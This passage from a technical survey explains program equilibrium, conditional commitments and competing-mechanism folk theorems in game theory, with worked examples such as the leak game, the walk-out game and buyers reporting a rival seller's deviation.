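| **Row: Row's text** | 1, 1 | 4, 1.5 | 1, 1 |
| **Row: Column's text** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.5, 4 |

Each of the three matching pairs is a program equilibrium, and so is a pair of "always D" programs. The folk theorem adds infinitely many others. If each player submits the text that favours them, both get 1, the same as they would get by playing the game without programs.

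A player who can commit first, openly and irrevocably, has a large advantage. Row could submit a text under which she cooperates just over a third of the time and Column always cooperates. Once Column has read it, he can get slightly more than 1 by submitting the same text and at most 1 by submitting anything else. So he submits it, and she gets almost 4.33. Xiong (2018), in *Commitment Design*, gives a simpler example. Two people want to spend an evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other a concert. Whoever commits first gets the evening they prefer.

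### Flexible and tough lawyers

With a suitable choice of devices, players can find their way to cooperation without predicting each other. Kalai and colleagues describe a divorcing couple whose settlement is a prisoner's dilemma. Each of them can hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one, or do without a lawyer and be either cooperative or aggressive. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. With the usual payoffs, Row gets:

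| Row's choice | Column: flexible lawyer | Column: tough lawyer | Column: cooperates, no lawyer | Column: aggressive, no lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **Cooperates, no lawyer** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Aggressive, no lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant. It never gives Row a lower payoff than another choice, and it gives a higher payoff than any other if Column also hires one. It is still an equilibrium for both players to hire tough lawyers, but a tough lawyer never gives a player a higher payoff than a flexible one and may give 2 less.

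The flexible lawyer corresponds to the clique program, but the argument doesn't carry over to a game in which players can submit any program. For any program P, there is a clique program with a different text. A player facing that clique program gets 3 by submitting an exact copy of it, but at most 1 by submitting P. So no program is weakly dominant. The couple avoid this problem because their list contains only one kind of flexible lawyer.

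FairBot isn't weakly dominant either. As with the clique program, an opponent can defect against FairBot's exact text and cooperate with every other program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* includes two "troll" programs of this kind, one aimed at its version of FairBot.

If no program is dominant, the result may depend on which programs are already common. The paper simulates populations in which programs with above-average payoffs spread. With full transparency, all 1,000 random starting mixtures of the eight programs ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. When the two trolls were added, 97.5% of mixtures still ended in full cooperation. With partial transparency, every population reached full cooperation at or above the thresholds in the earlier table. Below them, none did; most ended in mutual defection and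 a few kept cycling. In these simulations, populations usually reach full cooperation when it is possible, but the outcome depends on which programs the experimenters include.

### Talking first and negotiating in rounds

Players who talk beforehand can agree on one text, just as a buyer and a seller in an example from Kalai and colleagues agree on one of an estate agent's many contracts. But their interests still conflict over the terms, and Row can still hold out for her own text.

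Kalai and colleagues also suggest restricting the available devices to those that lead only to efficient or fair outcomes. An outcome is *efficient* if no other outcome makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. If the only available programs were the even text and "always D", the even text would be weakly dominant. But someone who knows the game would have to draw up this list.

In a draft labelled preliminary and incomplete, Xiong considers a planner who doesn't know which game the players face. The planner sets up a negotiation of up to K rounds, without restricting what players can commit to. In each round, the players take turns publicly proposing a strategy to follow, and then take turns voting on the proposals. If everyone accepts, the proposals become binding. If anyone rejects them, the next round begins, and if the last round fails, the players play the game without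 commitments.

A single round is enough in the prisoner's dilemma. If the players fail to agree, both defect and get 1. Suppose Row proposes to cooperate. If Column proposes to defect, Row will reject the agreement, because it would give her 0. If he proposes to cooperate, both accept and get 3, so he does. If Row instead proposes to defect, she can't get more than 1, because Column will reject any agreement that gives him 0. So Row proposes to cooperate, and both players cooperate.

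Xiong proves that with enough rounds, every equilibrium of the negotiation is efficient in games where players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. Here, an equilibrium must remain one from every point in the negotiation onwards. The proof assumes that if one player is indifferent between two outcomes, so is everyone else. Without this assumption, at least one equilibrium is still efficient.

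Adding a round never hurts anyone, because any player can reject the first proposals and get the outcome of the remaining rounds. If that outcome is inefficient, the players can use the extra round to agree on something better for everyone. The game has finitely many outcomes, so these improvements must eventually stop, and they can stop only at an efficient outcome.

For games with simultaneous moves, Xiong changes the last round. One version punishes the players if they still haven't agreed, which makes every equilibrium efficient under the same assumption about indifference. In the other, the players vote simultaneously and the proposals are binding unless everyone rejects them, which guarantees only that at least one equilibrium is efficient.

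The negotiation still requires enforcement, and Xiong assumes that players who break their commitments face an outcome worse than any in the game, such as a very large fine. The players also commit to definite actions rather than lotteries. In fight-or-relinquish, they would therefore remain at 2 each, because a player who had to relinquish would get 0 and so reject the proposal. This counts as efficient, since no single outcome is better for both players, but a fair lottery would give them 5 each.

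## Contracts that refer to contracts when players have private information

The players in Xiong's negotiations know one another's payoffs, as they do in nearly all the models so far. But firms rarely know their rivals' costs, and hostile governments rarely know each other's strength. Economists have asked how much conditional contracts can achieve when players lack this information, starting from two kinds of conditional commitment that firms and governments already use.

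### Price matching and reciprocal laws

Kalai and colleagues note that promises to match any competitor's price can make the monopoly price a dominant choice for every seller. Suppose two shops have no costs and share ten customers, who each buy from the cheaper shop and will pay up to $500. Both shops post a price of $500 and promise to match any lower posted price. Each then sells to five customers and takes $2,500. If one shop posts $400 instead, the other matches it, the customers still divide equally, and each shop takes only $2,000.

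This works only if the rival charges the price it posts. The rival could post $500 and promise to charge $50 less than whatever the matching shop posts. The matching shop would then match the posted $500, while the rival would charge $450 and sell to all ten customers, taking in $4,500. To prevent this, a matching clause has to respond to the rival's whole advertisement, including any rule for changing the price.

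Peters and Szentes discuss a version in which firm A moves first. A offers to sell at a high price if firm B does the same, and otherwise to sell at cost. If B believes this, it may as well charge the high price. But if both firms move at once and B sets the high price unconditionally, A does better to undercut it. B therefore needs a conditional contract too. If both contracts respond only to the other firm's price, they are consistent with both firms charging the high price and with both selling at cost.

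Pennsylvania's reciprocal tax exemption raises the same problem. If each state's law depended only on what the other state does, both mutual exemption and mutual taxation would be consistent with the two laws. "Reciprocal" must therefore describe the other state's *law*, which has to exempt Pennsylvanians now and stop exempting them if Pennsylvania changes its own law.

### Contracts that leave some choices open

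The contracts of Peters and Szentes, which identify each other by their Gödel codes, can leave a player several actions to choose from. The game therefore has two stages:

1. All players sign contracts at the same time. Together, the contracts determine which actions each player may still take.
2. The players see the contracts and choose from their permitted actions, again at the same time.

When the players know each other's payoffs and do not randomise, the contracts can support a combination of actions a* exactly when every player i gets at least the pure minimax value,

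uᵢ(a*) ≥ min over a₋ᵢ of [max over aᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)].

The contracts that support such a combination punish a lone deviator with fixed actions, much as Tennenholtz's programs do. Her best reply to those actions gives her at most her pure minimax value.

For the converse, suppose an equilibrium gave player i less than her pure minimax value. She could instead sign a contract that permits all her actions. However the other contracts respond to this change, the other players end up taking some actions a₋ᵢ. In an equilibrium of the second stage, her action is a best reply to a₋ᵢ, so she gets the maximum of uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) over all her actions. This maximum is at least her pure minimax value, so she gains by switching.

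In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, Row's unrestricted contract gets her 5 if Column cooperates and 1 if he defects, so no equilibrium can give her less than 1.

For the case where players can also choose their contracts at random, Peters and Szentes use the lottery of Kalai and colleagues to support correlated outcomes with rational probabilities. Contracts that leave choices open matter more when players have private information, because a player may want to use her information later without revealing it when she signs.

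### The choice of a contract as a message

In a *Bayesian game*, each player has a randomly drawn *type* that represents the player's private information. Everyone knows how likely each type is, but players see only their own.

Kalai and colleagues use a treasure hunt to show that commitment devices can carry such information. A treasure lies at one of three places, with equal probability, and it takes two people to dig it up. Player 1 lives at the first place and Player 2 at the second, and each knows whether the treasure is where they live. They can't talk, and each has to go to one place.

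Without devices, each player can stay at home if the treasure is there and otherwise go to the other player's home. They then meet at the treasure unless it is at the third place, so they succeed with probability 2/3. They can't do better, because a player who knows that the treasure isn't at home has to guess between two equally likely places. Each player therefore reaches the treasure with probability at most 1/3 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 2/3.

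The players can always find the treasure if each has two devices to choose from. The *stubborn* device always sends its owner home. The *flexible* device sends its owner to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if the other device is also flexible. Each player chooses the stubborn device if the treasure is at home and the flexible one otherwise. If the treasure is at player 1's home, she stays there and player 2 joins her. If it is at the third place, both devices are flexible and both players go there.

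The treasure hunters want the same thing, so neither minds what the other learns. In an example from Peters and Szentes, the players' interests partly conflict. Row has one of two equally likely types, and Column has no private information:

| | Type 1: Column plays L | Type 1: Column plays R | Type 2: Column plays L | Type 2: Column plays R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays U** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
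| **Row plays D** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

We call this the *walk-out game* because each type of Row has an action that leaves both players with 0. The players would like to play U and L when Row is type 1, and D and R when she is type 2, which gives them 3 each. Column needs to know Row's type to do his part, but once he knows it, he can get 4 by switching columns.

The following contracts solve the problem:

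- Row, if she is type 1, commits to U if Column has signed the agreed contract, and otherwise to D.
- Row, if she is type 2, commits to D if Column has signed the agreed contract, and otherwise to U.
- Column commits to L against Row's type 1 contract and to R against her type 2 contract. Against any other contract, he keeps both actions open.

Column learns Row's type from her contract, but he can't exploit it, because if he signs anything else, Row walks out and he gets 0. Row has no reason to sign the other type's contract, because she would also get 0. This agreement is *incentive compatible*, meaning that no type gains by posing as another.

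Without contracts, Row plays U as type 1 and D as type 2, and Column can toss a coin. Row's expected payoff is then 1 and Column's is 3.5. (The 2009 draft gives Column's payoff as 3/2, which doesn't follow from the table.) So Column is slightly worse off with the contracts, and he signs only because Row's contract would otherwise punish him.

### What a deviator learns

Row can't always make her information useless to a deviator. Another of the examples changes four of the cells:

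| | Type 1: Column plays L | Type 1: Column plays R | Type 2: Column plays L | Type 2: Column plays R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays U** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 | 2, −1 | 0, 4 |
| **Row plays D** | 0, 4 | 2, −1 | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Call this the *leak game*. The players again want U and L for type 1 and D and R for type 2.

A *mechanism designer* could arrange this. The designer is an outsider who privately asks Row for her type and then tells both players what to do, and players who agree to take part must obey. Row tells the truth, because a lie would reduce her payoff from 3 to 2. If either player refuses to take part, they play the ordinary game. It has an equilibrium in which everyone tosses a coin, which gives Row 1 and Column 2.5, so both prefer to take part. (The draft calls this equilibrium unique. There are others, and in some of them Column gets more than 3, so the argument depends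 on which one the players expect after a refusal.)

Contracts can't reach this outcome. Column's action has to depend on Row's type, and his contract can respond only to hers, so her two types must sign different contracts. Suppose Column signs a contract that leaves both his actions open. He then sees Row's contract, learns her type, and chooses. If she is type 1 and punishes him by playing U with probability π, he gets

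- 3π + 4(1 − π) = 4 − π from L,
- 4π − (1 − π) = 5π − 1 from R.

Column takes the larger of the two payoffs. Row minimizes it by choosing π = 5/6, which still gives Column 19/6, or about 3.17. The calculation for type 2 is the same with the actions reversed. Since 19/6 is more than 3, Column always deviates.

If Column didn't know Row's type, she could punish him much more severely. She could play D as type 1 and U as type 2. Each of his actions would then give him 4 against one type and −1 against the other, or 1.5 on average. The difference comes from the order of two operations. For a given punishment, an uninformed deviator gets

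max over a of E[u(a)],

the best average payoff from a single action. An informed deviator gets

E[max over a of u(a)],

the average of the best payoffs against each type. The second number is never smaller than the first.

This comparison is at the heart of the general theorem that Peters and Szentes prove for private information. Take a rule that specifies the players' actions for every combination of types. Contracts can support the rule exactly when there are:

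- a division of each player's types into groups, where all types in a group sign the same contract;
- a set of permitted actions for each player, which may depend on the other players' types only through their groups;
- a set of punishing actions against each possible deviator, which again may depend only on the groups.

Two conditions must hold. First, no type may gain by signing another type's contract and then taking the best action it permits. Second, no type may gain by signing a contract outside the agreement, even if the player uses what the others' contracts reveal.

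The punishing sets don't depend on how the player deviates, because the lemma on fixed punishments described earlier also covers players with types. The punishers' final choices from those sets may still depend on the deviation.

The first condition is easy to overlook. A third example in the 2009 draft, with three types, is meant to show that contracts can achieve more than the ordinary game but less than a designer. Types 1 and 2 are supposed to toss coins and get 1, while type 3 plays D and Column answers with R. But type 1 would get 2 and type 2 would get 3 by signing type 3's contract, so the proposed agreement isn't an equilibrium. The leak game is enough to show that contracts can achieve less than a designer, which is how Peters and Szentes summarise their result in the 2012 abstract.

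### When the information does no harm

In the leak game, Column's own payoffs depend on Row's type. Often a player's type affects only that player's payoffs, as when each bidder at an auction knows what the item is worth to them. If types are also independent of one another, the players have *independent private values*, and Peters and Szentes show that contracts can then achieve everything a designer can.

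A designer might have the punishers act differently depending on their types, which produces some probability distribution over their actions when averaged over the types. Under the contracts in the proof, the punishers instead keep all their actions open and draw from that same distribution whatever their types are. The deviator is no better off than under the designer, because her payoff depends only on the punishers' actions and her own type. Learning the punishers' types doesn't help her, because their actions no longer depend on their types. The proof assumes that the punishers will carry out these draws even if they would prefer other actions.

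The punishers may also not know the *deviator's* type, and so not know which punishment would hurt her most. Forges and Salomon (2014), in *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation*, study games with a *uniform* punishment, which holds every type of a player to that type's own minimax value. In one example, two members of a university department each decide whether to attend a committee meeting. If at least one goes, each gets 1. A member who stays away also gets the value θ of the time saved, which only that member knows. A member can punish a colleague by staying away, which leaves the colleague with at most the larger of 1 (from going) and θ (from staying away). No other punishment could make this maximum lower, whatever θ is.

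### Commitments that keep a type hidden

Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, extends the device spaces of Kalai and colleagues to players who commit after learning their types. She shows that conditional commitments can produce exactly the payoffs that meet three requirements:

- They are *feasible*, meaning that some correlated strategy, which may depend on the types, produces them.
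- They are incentive compatible.
- They are *interim individually rational*. "Interim" refers to the stage at which players know their own types but not the others'.

For the last requirement, the other players need a punishment plan τ against each player i. The plan may depend on the punishers' own types. For every type tᵢ, the agreed payoff must be at least

max over a of E[uᵢ(a, τ(t₋ᵢ), t) | tᵢ],

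where t₋ᵢ stands for the punishers' types and t for everyone's. A single plan must work against all of player i's types, because the punishers can't see which type they face. The maximum is outside the expectation, so the deviator doesn't learn the punishers' types either. As Forges and Serrano (2011), in *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information*, point out, only the agreement itself has to be incentive compatible, not the punishment plans. The players report their types once, with the agreement in view.

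The agreement in the leak game meets all three requirements, since Column gets 3 and Row can hold an uninformed Column to 1.5. A small device space is enough to support it. Row's device contains the word "agree" and a type. Column's contains "agree" and a fall-back action, which he picks by tossing a coin. If both agree, the devices play (U, L) or (D, R), depending on the type Row entered. Each player can instead decline and name an action. If Column declines, Row's device plays D if she entered type 1 and U if she entered type 2, and Column averages 1.5. If Row declines, Column's device plays his fall-back action, and Row averages 1.

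This works because Column's devices can respond to the type in Row's device only if Column agrees. Kalai and colleagues excluded devices that react to a punisher's fall-back action for a similar reason. Peters and Szentes allow every contract that players can write in their language, and their players read all the contracts before acting, so Row cannot hide her type. The two theorems differ because they assume different things about what a deviator can read.

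With private information, commitment and repetition are also no longer interchangeable. Forges and Salomon show this with a version of the game in which a couple choose between two events. Row prefers boxing and Column prefers a concert. A moderate person gets 3 from the preferred event with company, 1 from the other event with company, and 0 from either event alone. A stubborn person gets 3 from the preferred event and 1 from the other, with or without company. Under the agreement, two moderate people toss a coin to choose the event, a moderate person accompanies a stubborn one to the stubborn person's preferred event, and two stubborn people go out separately.

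Let q be the probability that Column is moderate. If Row is moderate and admits it, she expects

2q + 1 · (1 − q) = 1 + q.

If Row claims to be stubborn, she gets 3 when Column is moderate, which has probability q, but ends up alone and gets 0 when he is stubborn, so her expected payoff is 3q. Honesty is at least as good for her if q is at most ½. By symmetry, the same limit applies to Row's probability of being moderate. When both probabilities are within this limit, binding commitments can support the agreement.

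Now suppose they repeat the game forever and care only about their long-run average payoffs. Row can falsely claim to be stubborn, learn Column's type from his reply, and then decide whether to keep to the agreement. If he is stubborn, she breaks it rather than sit alone every evening, and he can push her average payoff no lower than her minimax value of ¾. Lying now gives her an expected payoff of 3q + ¾(1 − q), so honesty is at least as good only if q is at most 1/5.

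When the committee game is repeated without discounting, it may have no equilibrium if both members probably value the meeting more than their time but each might value their time very highly. The one-shot game with commitments doesn't have this problem, because commitments can always reproduce the payoffs of the one-shot game's ordinary equilibria.

### Disclosing a type on condition

When q is more than ½, the couple's agreement fails because a moderate person can falsely claim to be stubborn. If the couple could prove their types, they could use the agreement for any value of q. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, study players who can prove or withhold their types but can't fake them. Each player's device determines how the player acts and whether to disclose the player's type, and both can depend on the other players' devices.

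They prove that the equilibrium payoffs are then exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational. Incentive compatibility is no longer required, because the agreement applies only to players who disclose their information, and players who don't are punished. This allows efficient agreements that were impossible before. For example, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, incentive compatibility can rule out every efficient way of trading.

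The players also have to disclose their types *conditionally*. The theorem's punishment works against a deviator who doesn't know the punishers' types, so the devices must hide those types from anyone whose device isn't the agreed one. If disclosure were unconditional, a deviator could exploit the information, as Column does in the leak game.

DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries in a dispute over territory. Country 1 offers to divide the territory, and if country 2 rejects the division, they fight. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak. If country 1 thinks the army is probably weak, it makes a low offer, which country 2 rejects if its army is strong. Both would avoid the damage of war if country 2 could prove its strength before the offer.

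The ability to provide proof often suffices, because others take silence as a sign of weakness. But here the inspectors who assess the army would also discover a weak point, which is equally likely to be in either of two places. Country 1 would gain z by attacking the right place and lose more than z by attacking the wrong one, so it would attack only after an inspection. Country 2 may therefore refuse inspectors and go to war instead. A conditional device lets country 2 admit inspectors on the condition that country 1's device rules out the attack and commits to a division that reflects the army's true strength.

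The devices in this theorem recognise one another by identity, as clique programs do, so they don't cooperate with different devices that would act in the same way. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also write programs that extend Oesterheld's simulating program. These must stop even with more than two players, and they must handle cases where a program needs another player's type before it can cooperate. The programs form an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their work as the first study of program equilibrium with private information.

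### Agreements that can't punish a refusal

All these results assume that players can bind themselves to punish. But a firm can't always commit to selling at a loss to punish another firm for refusing to join a cartel. Celik and Peters assume that contracts bind the players only if everyone agrees. Otherwise, the players choose whatever suits them in the ordinary game, which Celik and Peters call the *default game*.

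The contracting game has two rounds. In the first, each player makes a precise, vague or empty announcement about his or her own type and proposes a list of mechanisms, one for each combination of announcements. If the players' lists match, the mechanism for the announcements they made becomes binding. In the second round, the players report their types to this mechanism, which determines their actions.

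Even if the players go on to disagree, the announcements change what they believe in the default game. Celik and Peters compare this to a couple who discuss marriage but don't marry. Each has learned something about the other, so their relationship doesn't go back to what it was.

Their main example has two firms that choose how much to produce. Firm 1's unit cost is 48 or 56, firm 2's is 52 or 80, and the price is 80 minus total output. Each firm thinks the other's two possible costs are equally likely. If firm 1 has a cost of 48 and refuses an agreement without learning firm 2's cost, it expects a profit of 196. If it refuses after firm 2 has announced its cost, it gets 256 when that cost is 80 and about 128.4 when it is 52, which averages about 192.2. An agreement that gives firm 1 a profit of 194 would therefore be acceptable to it only if firm 2 reveals its cost in the first round.

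The effect is larger in the walk-out game, which Celik and Peters don't discuss. If Column refuses without knowing Row's type, he gets 3.5 in the default game, so he won't accept 3. But if Row announces her type first, Column would get 0 by refusing, because he would try to exploit what he knows and Row would walk out to protect herself. He therefore accepts 3, although Row hasn't committed to any punishment.

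In the leak game, Row would be making a mistake if she revealed her type in the first round, because an informed Column gets 19/6 in the default game. She can instead make an empty announcement in the first round and report her type in the second, when Column is already bound. The table shows what Column can get by refusing or deviating. He accepts the agreement if this is no more than 3.

| What happens if Column refuses or deviates | Walk-out game | Leak game |
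|---|---|---|
| **Default game, Row's type unknown** | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| **Default game, Row's type known** | 0 | 3.17 |
| **Binding punishment, Row's type unknown** | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Binding punishment, Row's type known** | 0 | 3.17 |

A designer who must offer a contract that every type accepts, and who can't punish a refusal, is limited to the first row and so fails in the walk-out game. In Celik and Peters's model, the players can choose between the first two rows and succeed in both games. They can reach every outcome that such a designer can, and more in some games. In Peters and Szentes's model, the contracts put Column in the last row in both games, because the players have no second round in which to report their types.

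In *Cheap talk and commitment in Bayesian games*, Forges (2016) considers players who talk without a mediator and can still reject a contract after exchanging information. Row then has to tell Column her type before he is bound. In the leak game, the contract would have to give him at least 19/6. The players could achieve this with a lottery. With probability 5/6 they would play as before, and with probability 1/6 Row would switch to her other action, which gives her 0 and Column 4. Column's expected payoff would then be exactly 19/6, and Row's would be 2.5 instead of 3.

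Such a contract doesn't always exist. According to *Feasibility and individual rationality in two-person Bayesian games*, some games have no solution when only one player has private information and both must approve after that player has sent a signal. A solution exists if the uninformed player has a uniform punishment against the informed one.

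## Competing mechanisms in which agents report a deviation

All the contracts so far respond directly to the other players' contracts. A shop often can't write such a contract because it can't reliably read its rival's discount rules. But its customers see both shops' offers and can tell each shop about the other.

Economists call the parties that make binding offers *principals* and the parties that respond *agents*. A principal's *mechanism* is a rule that turns the agents' messages into the principal's action. In an auction, for example, the messages are bids. When mechanisms compete, several principals post their mechanisms at the same time, and the agents see all of them before sending private messages to each principal.

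Suppose two sellers with no costs face three buyers, who each want one item and will pay up to $10 for it. Prices are in whole dollars, and each seller charges everyone the same price. The buyers go to the cheaper seller, or choose at random if the prices are equal. If both sellers charge $10, each earns $15 on average. But either could charge $9 instead, serve all three buyers and earn $27. If the sellers simply set prices, they undercut each other until the price is at most $2.

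### The buyers name the price

Yamashita (2010), in *Mechanism Games With Multiple Principals and Three or More Agents*, studies markets of this kind. His solution is for each principal to ask the agents what to do. In the sellers' market, both sellers post this mechanism:

"Each buyer privately names a price to me. I charge the price that at least two of them name. If no two agree, I charge $10."

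The buyers then behave as follows:

1. They look at what both sellers have posted.
2. If both have posted this mechanism, every buyer names $10 to both sellers.
3. If one seller has posted anything else, every buyer names $0 to the other seller.

Suppose seller 2 posts a flat price of $9. The buyers then name a price of $0 to seller 1, who has to give her goods away, so seller 2 sells nothing. No other mechanism would earn him anything either, since he can't undercut a price of zero. He therefore keeps to the agreed mechanism and earns $15.

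No buyer alone can change either outcome, because the other two agree. Seller 1's mechanism doesn't mention seller 2. The buyers check whether seller 2 has posted the agreed text, as the equality test does for programs.

If the buyers had private information, such as how much they would pay, each would report it and recommend a *rule* instead of a price. The rule would turn everyone's reports into a price. With any number of agents, the principal applies a rule if all of them, or all but one, recommend it.

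Yamashita's theorem is for three or more agents. It states that each principal has a threshold payoff, and that an outcome is an equilibrium outcome exactly when it is incentive compatible and gives every principal at least that threshold. For principal j, the threshold is

min over the others' mechanisms of [max over j's mechanism of (min over the agents' equilibria of j's payoff)].

The other principals choose their mechanisms to hurt j, and j chooses its best reply. Given all the mechanisms, the agents then send the equilibrium messages that are worst for j. In the sellers' market the threshold is 0, so every price from $0 to $10 can be an equilibrium price.

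Yamashita considers only mechanisms that choose definite actions, and Szentes points out in a 2009 draft that this makes punishments harsher. An example is the coin-matching game, in which Row wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, with three added agents who don't care who wins. The agents see which side Row posts and recommend the other to Column, so Row loses 1, her maximin payoff in single actions. If she could post a coin toss, the agents wouldn't know which side to recommend, and she would average 0.

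### Markets with one or two buyers

A single buyer would always name $0, whether or not anyone had deviated. Szentes notes in the same draft that if firms must rely on one consumer's report of their rivals' prices, only the competitive price can last.

Two buyers are enough in some markets. Seller 1 could charge $0 if both buyers name that price and $10 otherwise. Neither buyer can lower the price alone, and both are happy to report a deviation.

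This fails if the buyers' interests differ. Suppose buyer 2 owns 60% of seller 2's business, and seller 2 posts a flat price of $9. If seller 1 still charges $10, seller 2 takes $18 from the two buyers. Buyer 2's share is $10.80, and he gains another $1 by buying an item worth $10 for $9, so he gains $11.80 in total. If he helped to punish seller 2, he would gain only a free item worth $10. He therefore names $10 and blocks the punishment.

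Seller 1 could instead charge $0 if just one buyer names it. But then buyer 1 would name $0 even when seller 2 had kept to the agreement. Seller 1 would receive the same messages whether or not seller 2 had deviated, $0 from buyer 1 and $10 from buyer 2, so she couldn't tell which buyer was misleading her. If there is a third buyer who has no stake in seller 2, the two independent buyers outvote the owner.

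In Yamashita's earlier working paper on two principals and two agents, *Recommendation Mechanisms and Mechanism Design with Multiple Principals, and Multiple Agents*, the principal punishes both agents if their recommendations differ. This requires an action that deters both of them, and here seller 1 has none. Even if she refused to sell to anyone, buyer 2 would be content, because both buyers would then buy from seller 2.

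### Mechanisms that describe mechanisms

Preston McAfee, who also devised the clique program, showed in 1993 that agents may need to tell each principal which mechanisms the other principals have posted. This leads to a regress, because one principal's mechanism should respond to a second principal's, which should respond to the first's, and so on.

Suppose a mechanism accepts one of ten messages from a single buyer and sets one of two prices. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such mechanisms, so ten messages aren't enough for the buyer to report which one the rival has posted. Allowing 1,024 messages doesn't help, because there would then be 2¹⁰²⁴ mechanisms. However many messages we allow, there are more mechanisms than messages.

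Larry Epstein and Michael Peters solved this problem in 1999 by constructing a "universal" set of messages that lets agents convey both their own information and the relevant features of the other principals' offers. According to Yamashita, each message consists of the agent's type and a sequence of expected payoffs that reflects what the other principal is offering. Epstein and Peters proved that mechanisms using these messages can reproduce every equilibrium outcome of any competing-mechanism game in their setting, where each agent deals with only one principal.

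Their result doesn't identify which outcomes those are, and the messages are complicated. Yamashita avoids the regress because his buyers only tell seller 1 which of eleven prices to charge in response to seller 2's mechanism, and never describe the mechanism itself.

### Seven players and two keys

Peters and Troncoso Valverde (2012), in *A Folk Theorem for Competing Mechanisms*, complain that Yamashita's threshold is hard to use because calculating it requires knowing how the agents would respond to every possible combination of mechanisms. They therefore regard his characterisation as little more than a restatement of the definition of equilibrium. They want conditions that depend only on the players' actions, information and payoffs.

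In their model, every player can have private information, post a mechanism and take an action. They prove that with seven or more players, every outcome that is incentive compatible and individually rational is an equilibrium outcome. The punishers may coordinate their random draws and act on their own private information. If nobody has private information, the equilibrium outcomes are the correlated strategies that give each player at least the payoff the others could hold that player to by correlating their punishments.

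The construction has two stages. In the first, each player posts a mechanism that follows the others' recommendations. Each also draws a random number between 0 and 1 and publishes it, together with his or her type, in a message that takes two keys to decrypt. To hide the number 6, for example, a player could multiply it by the keys 2.5 and 4 and publish 60. Someone who knows only the key 2.5 can work out that the hidden number times the other key is 24, but this rules out almost no values of the hidden number.

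The player privately sends one key to three of the others and the second key to another three, which makes seven players in all. In the second stage, the recipients pass the keys on, and each mechanism uses the version of each key that most of its three recipients report, so one player's misreport has no effect, as with the buyers. The mechanisms then decrypt everyone's type and random number, and use the numbers in a jointly controlled lottery, like that of Kalai and colleagues, to pick the outcome or the punishment.

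The players publish their types before they know whether anyone has deviated. They report honestly because they expect the agreement to go ahead. If they later have to punish someone, they can't change what they published, even if the punishment makes them wish they had lied.

The deviator must not learn the punishers' types, so the other players send the deviator random keys. They also send random recommendations. Under the rules, a mechanism that responds to messages is binding only if all the other players, or all but one, make the same recommendation, so the deviator can commit only to a fixed action. If we added five idle players to the leak game, this construction would hold Column to 1.5, the bound for an uninformed deviator, even though Row's action would depend on her type.

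### Principals who can read each other's contracts

Szentes (2015) lets principals respond to each other's contracts as well as to the agents' messages. In his example, two firms with no costs sell goods to one consumer. A consumer of type A values firm 1's good at 9 and firm 2's at 8.5, and a consumer of type B has these values reversed. The two types are equally likely, and prices are whole numbers. If the firms simply set prices, their combined profit is at most 2.

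Each firm instead signs a contract that sets its price at 0 if the other firm has not signed its agreed contract. Otherwise, the price is 9 if the consumer reports preferring this firm's good and 10 if the consumer reports anything else. The consumer reports truthfully and pays 9 for the preferred good, so the firms together make 9, the most they could. The contracts refer to one another through Gödel codes, like those of Peters and Szentes.

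One consumer is enough here because the firms don't need anyone to report a deviation. The consumer supplies only the information missing from the contracts.

The agents' reports still restrict what the principals can achieve, because an agent may tell different lies to different principals. Suppose an agent is of type 1 or type 2 and gets a payoff of 1 if two principals choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. The principals want to take action 1 for type 1 and action 2 for type 2. The agent gets 0 whether it tells both the truth or lies to both, so the plan is incentive compatible in the usual sense. But the agent gets 1 if it tells one principal the truth and lies to the other. Szentes therefore requires *strong* incentive compatibility, which also rules out gains from inconsistent lies.

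His folk theorem states that the contracts can support an outcome if and only if it is an equilibrium outcome after some set of *ordinary* contracts, which respond only to messages, and gives each principal at least a minimax value calculated from ordinary contracts. If nobody has private information, this value is the pure minimax value of the principals' game, and neither the number of agents nor their preferences matter.

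With three or more agents, ordinary contracts that rely on agents' reports can support every outcome that contracts on contracts can support by reading other contracts directly. The 2009 draft proves this using Yamashita's voting. In this comparison, principals may leave some of their actions open until the last stage.

### How low a deviator's payoff can go

The next table gives the lowest payoff the other players can force on a deviator in two games used earlier, the coin-matching game and the game in which players 1 and 2 try to choose the same action without letting player 3 predict it. If there are agents, they don't care about the outcome. Where a theorem needs seven players, idle players are added to reach that number.

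| Model | Who detects a deviation | Coin-matching game | Three-player game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tennenholtz's programs** | the other programs | 0 | ¾ |
| **Kalai and colleagues' devices** | the other devices | 0 | ½ |
| **Szentes's contracts, without randomisation** | the other contracts | 1 | 1 |
| **Yamashita's mechanisms, without randomisation** | three or more agents | −1 | 0 |
| **Peters and Troncoso Valverde's mechanisms** | the other players | 0 | ½ |

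Yamashita's bounds are the lowest, although his principals can't read each other's mechanisms. In his model, a deviator has to post a definite action or a rule that leads to one, and the agents see it before they recommend a punishment. Under Szentes's contracts, a deviator can wait to choose her actions until she has seen how the others respond. In the other three models, she can hide her action by randomising, and the bound then depends on whether the punishers can coordinate their random draws.

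### Whether the agents will go along

In the sellers' market, the buyers recommend a price of $10 although they would all prefer $0. Peters and Troncoso Valverde explain that agents follow the majority because they expect everyone else to do so and know that a lone dissenter has no effect. This is an equilibrium, but not an attractive one for the buyers, since any two of them could name $0 and get the good for free.

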